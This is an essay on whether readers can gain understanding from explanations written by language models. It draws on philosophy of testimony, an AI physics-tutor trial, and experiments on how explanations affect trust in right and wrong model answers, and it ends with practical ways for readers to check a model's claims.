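A pupil who learns from a teacher that ice floats because it is less dense than water may still not understand why it floats. Grimm (2019), in *Transmitting Understanding and Know-How*, quotes Myles Burnyeat, a scholar of ancient philosophy, who held that nobody can see a connection for you. You can learn from someone else that certain statements prove a theorem, but you have to see for yourself how they prove it. Alison Hills reaches a similar conclusion. She thinks understanding is an ability, and people rarely acquire an ability, such as riding a bike, just by listening.

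Grimm thinks these examples make passing on understanding look harder than it is. If you ask a friend why she is late and she says "Traffic", you understand immediately, because you already know how traffic delays people. Grimm compares a harder explanation to a corkscrew that someone hands you in pieces. You end up with a corkscrew only if you can put the pieces together. So how easily an explanation passes on understanding, if it does at all, depends on how well prepared the listener is.

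In *Can Testimony Generate Understanding?*, Malfatti (2019) asks whether a teacher has to understand a subject for her pupils to come to understand it. Her example is Lilith, a science teacher who denies that people are warming the planet but teaches the standard theory well. Lilith can apply the theory to a retreating glacier and explain why sea levels are rising. Malfatti argues that Lilith understands the theory but not climate change itself, because she rejects the best account of it. Lilith's pupils believe what she tells them, so they can come to understand climate change even though she doesn't.

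Lilith might even teach her pupils something new. In another example, she is the first to realize that warming could have caused a plague of rats in southern India by killing off the cats that eat them. If she is right, her pupils are the first people to understand the plague.

Lilith's case doesn't directly apply to models, because she lacks only belief in the theory. Searle would say that a model also doesn't understand it, and Malfatti's argument requires a teacher who does. But Malfatti allows in a note that listeners who already partly understand a subject may learn more about it from a speaker who doesn't understand it at all, as long as the information is true. Many people who use models at work probably have this partial understanding.

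It seems much more plausible that readers build their own understanding from a text than that they receive it complete from the writer. If so, people can come to understand a subject from a model's explanation even if the model doesn't understand it, as long as the text contains what they need. For example, an actor who has memorized a good lecture on the tides can deliver it to a class, and some of the students will come to understand the tides even if the actor never does. If understanding did have to come from the writer, a model that had none could give its readers knowledge at best.

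The actor, though, can't help a student who gets stuck. Lilith can work out which false belief a confused student has to give up, because she understands how the parts of the theory fit together. Models do answer follow-up questions, so their value as teachers depends a lot on whether those answers are closer to Lilith's or to an actor's guesses.

### A trial in a physics course

Students can learn from text that a model writes. *AI tutoring outperforms in-class active learning* (Kestin, Miller and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomized trial that compared an AI tutor with ordinary classes, in which students worked on problems together and got feedback from the instructor. The preprint, *AI Tutoring Outperforms Active Learning*, describes 194 students in a large physics course at Harvard, split into two groups. Each group had one lesson with the tutor and one in class, so the result can't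 be due to one group having better students.

The students learned significantly more with the tutor, and in less time. According to the preprint's abstract, they learned more than twice as much. The tutor was compared with classes in a course that Miller described to the Harvard Gazette as already "very, very well taught" (*Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled*, 2024).

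However, the tutor had a lot of help from people who understand physics. According to The Hechinger Report, Kestin gave it the same feedback notes he planned to use in class, and it was instructed to encourage students to try each problem before it revealed the answer. It was therefore in much the same position as Lackey's teacher, who works from good books. The trial also can't separate the effect of the explanations' quality from the effects of a tutor's other advantages, such as letting students go at their own pace.

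Kestin and colleagues warn that students who use ChatGPT without such guidance can complete assignments without thinking critically. We would expect this if students have to work out an understanding for themselves. A chatbot that gives the finished answer may let them skip that work, which they still have to do with a tutor that makes them try first.

### When the answer may be wrong

Outside a course like this, nobody has checked the material in advance, and readers have to decide whether to believe it. Explanations might help them catch mistakes or make the mistakes more convincing. Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) tested this in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* with five groups of 25 people. The problems came from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam. They recruited high school graduates, who could follow an explanation but would mostly be unable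 to solve the problems. Each participant judged eight answers by DeepSeek-R1, four of them wrong, and earned 25 cents for every correct judgment.

| What participants saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| An explanation arguing that it was right | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
| A summary of the reasoning trace | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
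| The full reasoning trace | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| Arguments for and against the answer | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In a study by Palod and colleagues, participants distinguished right from wrong answers better with every kind of explanation than with none, and they did as well with the full trace as with arguments on both sides. "False trust", the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation, at 47.3 percent. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that traces and one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them, and that only arguments on both sides help people tell right answers from wrong ones.

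Only the one-sided explanations increased acceptance of wrong answers, by about four judgments in a hundred. That increase could easily be due to chance, and the main text reports no significance tests.

More worryingly, participants rated 83.0 percent of the one-sided explanations as helpful for understanding how the AI had reached its answer, but only 56.5 percent of the traces. A different model had written the one-sided explanations afterwards, so they couldn't be a record of how DeepSeek-R1 reached its answers (traces aren't always faithful either). Participants accepted 86.7 percent of the answers when they found the trace helpful, but only 35.6 percent when they found it unhelpful. They were no more accurate when they found it helpful, judging 55.8 percent of the answers correctly, compared with 66.7 percent when they found it unhelpful.

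Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026), in *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, gave 320 people everyday questions, such as whether a particular student would pass a class. Participants saw a table of facts about each student and GPT-4o's prediction. Three quarters of them also saw an explanation, in neutral, persuasive or extremely persuasive wording. Participants' accuracy didn't differ significantly between these conditions, but they followed the model's predictions more often when they saw a neutral explanation than when they saw none. More persuasive wording didn't increase this further.

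It may seem odd that people can follow a mostly correct model more often without being right more often. The change in their accuracy is

*p*Δ*R* − (1 − *p*)Δ*W*

where *p* is the share of the model's predictions that are right, Δ*R* is the change in how often people follow its right predictions, and Δ*W* is the change for its wrong ones. GPT-4o was right about 70 percent of the time. If an explanation makes people follow 3 percent more of the right predictions and 7 percent more of the wrong ones, in percentage points, the change is 0.7 × 3 − 0.3 × 7 = 0. Something like this may have happened, because much of the increase came from wrong predictions. But Marusich and colleagues found this in an exploratory analysis, which is weaker evidence than a test planned in advance. The explanations also had little to add, since participants could already see the facts behind each prediction.

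*Quality Without Usefulness* (Lukassen, Herrmann and colleagues, 2026) used two language models, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, as judges instead of people. A forecasting program predicted a household's weekly electricity use, and the judges estimated how far off each forecast was. They were right 45.0 percent of the time without an explanation, 47.9 percent with one, and 45.8 percent with a placebo, which was an explanation of the forecast for a different week. These differences were not significant. The judges' average confidence, on a scale of 1 to 5, was 3.81 without an explanation, 3.95 with a real one, and 3.90 with the placebo.

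Lukassen and colleagues conclude that text raises confidence regardless of its content. Their evidence is weak, because the increases are tiny and the placebo's effect narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance (*p* = 0.051).

In another experiment, which gave a much clearer result, they corrupted the program's input so that its forecasts were wrong for the season, then asked the judges whether each forecast was reliable. The judges flagged 30.0 percent of the corrupted forecasts as unreliable when they saw no explanation, but only 15.0 percent when they saw one. The explanations described the corrupted figures as if they made sense. Nobody has repeated this experiment with people as judges, so we don't know whether people would be misled as often.

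### Fluency as a sign of knowledge

Readers may take fluent writing as a sign that the writer knows the subject, which could link these results. Chacón Sartori points out that people have long treated fluent explanation as a sign of understanding. It was a fairly good sign when only people wrote explanations, because people usually get stuck explaining what they don't understand.

Suppose half of a group of people know how a zipper works. If 80 percent of those who know can write a fluent explanation, and only 10 percent of the others can, then a fluent explanation has an 89 percent chance of coming from someone who knows. Suppose also that a model is right about half the questions in a difficult subject, and writes equally fluently whether it is right or wrong. A fluent answer from this model has only a 50 percent chance of being right, so readers who judge it by its fluency, as they would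 a person's explanation, will trust it far too much. Fluency also becomes weaker evidence of knowledge in texts with a person's name on them, since that person may have used a model to write them.

Lukassen and colleagues compare their placebo result to a 1978 study by Ellen Langer and colleagues, in which experimenters asked people at a photocopier to let them go first. The empty reason "because I have to make copies" worked almost as well as a real one when the request was small, but no better than giving no reason when the request was large. So people may be less easily satisfied by an empty explanation when more is at stake.

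This mechanism is plausible, but the three experiments don't establish it, because none of them compared fluent and clumsy versions of the same explanation. Lukassen and colleagues present it as a hypothesis.

Trusting a fluent answer is also often sensible, because models are right about most of the things people ask them. Palod and colleagues deliberately made half the answers wrong. If 95 percent had been right, and people had accepted right and wrong answers at the same rates as the group with one-sided explanations, they would have judged only about 72 percent correctly. Someone who accepted every answer would have judged 95 percent correctly. Too much suspicion therefore also leads to mistakes. But a reader who accepts everything will miss the few wrong answers, which read just like the right ones.

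### Checks that still work

A reader can ask the model to apply its explanation to a new case, such as ice in pure alcohol. This works only if the reader can check the answer another way, because the model will write about alcohol as fluently as it wrote about water. Readers who work out the new case before asking also test their own understanding of the explanation.

Asking the model the same question in a separate conversation requires less knowledge, since anyone can notice a contradiction. Palod and colleagues cite a study by Kim and colleagues in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while inconsistencies and sources made them rely less on wrong ones. But comparing answers won't reveal an error that the model makes every time.

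A prediction is better still when the reader can wait to see whether it comes true. Suppose a model says that a houseplant's leaves are turning yellow because the soil is too wet. The owner can feel the soil, water the plant less and see whether the new leaves stay green. The prediction shouldn't also follow from other explanations, because advice can work for the wrong reason, as Claude's often seemed to when it tuned a compiler. If the owner also moves the plant to a sunny window, its recovery won't show that wet soil was the problem.

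Sources help only if readers check that they support the claim, which the New York lawyers could have done by looking up the cases ChatGPT had invented. In *Trust Me on This* (Łajewska and Balog, 2026), people compared pairs of AI-generated responses, then judged them again with extra information. Showing the passages behind a response increased trust more than the other additions did, but only for factual or technical questions. People's trust also didn't always match the quality of the responses, so a list of sources can make a bad answer more convincing.

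All these checks are easier for people who already know something about the subject. In the study by Palod and colleagues, the few participants who said they knew how to solve a problem judged 80.0 percent of the answers correctly without any explanation. Those who said they couldn't solve it judged 46.7 percent correctly, about the same as guessing. With the full trace, they reached 58.9 percent.

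The people who most need an explanation are thus often the least able to check it. Someone who asks a model why a scan shows a shadow on the lung can't test the explanation on another case, may not be able to follow the medical literature, and can't safely wait to see whether the model's prediction comes true. They can only rely on the model's record on similar scans, if anyone has measured it, or on a doctor who can examine the scan and is accountable for the advice.
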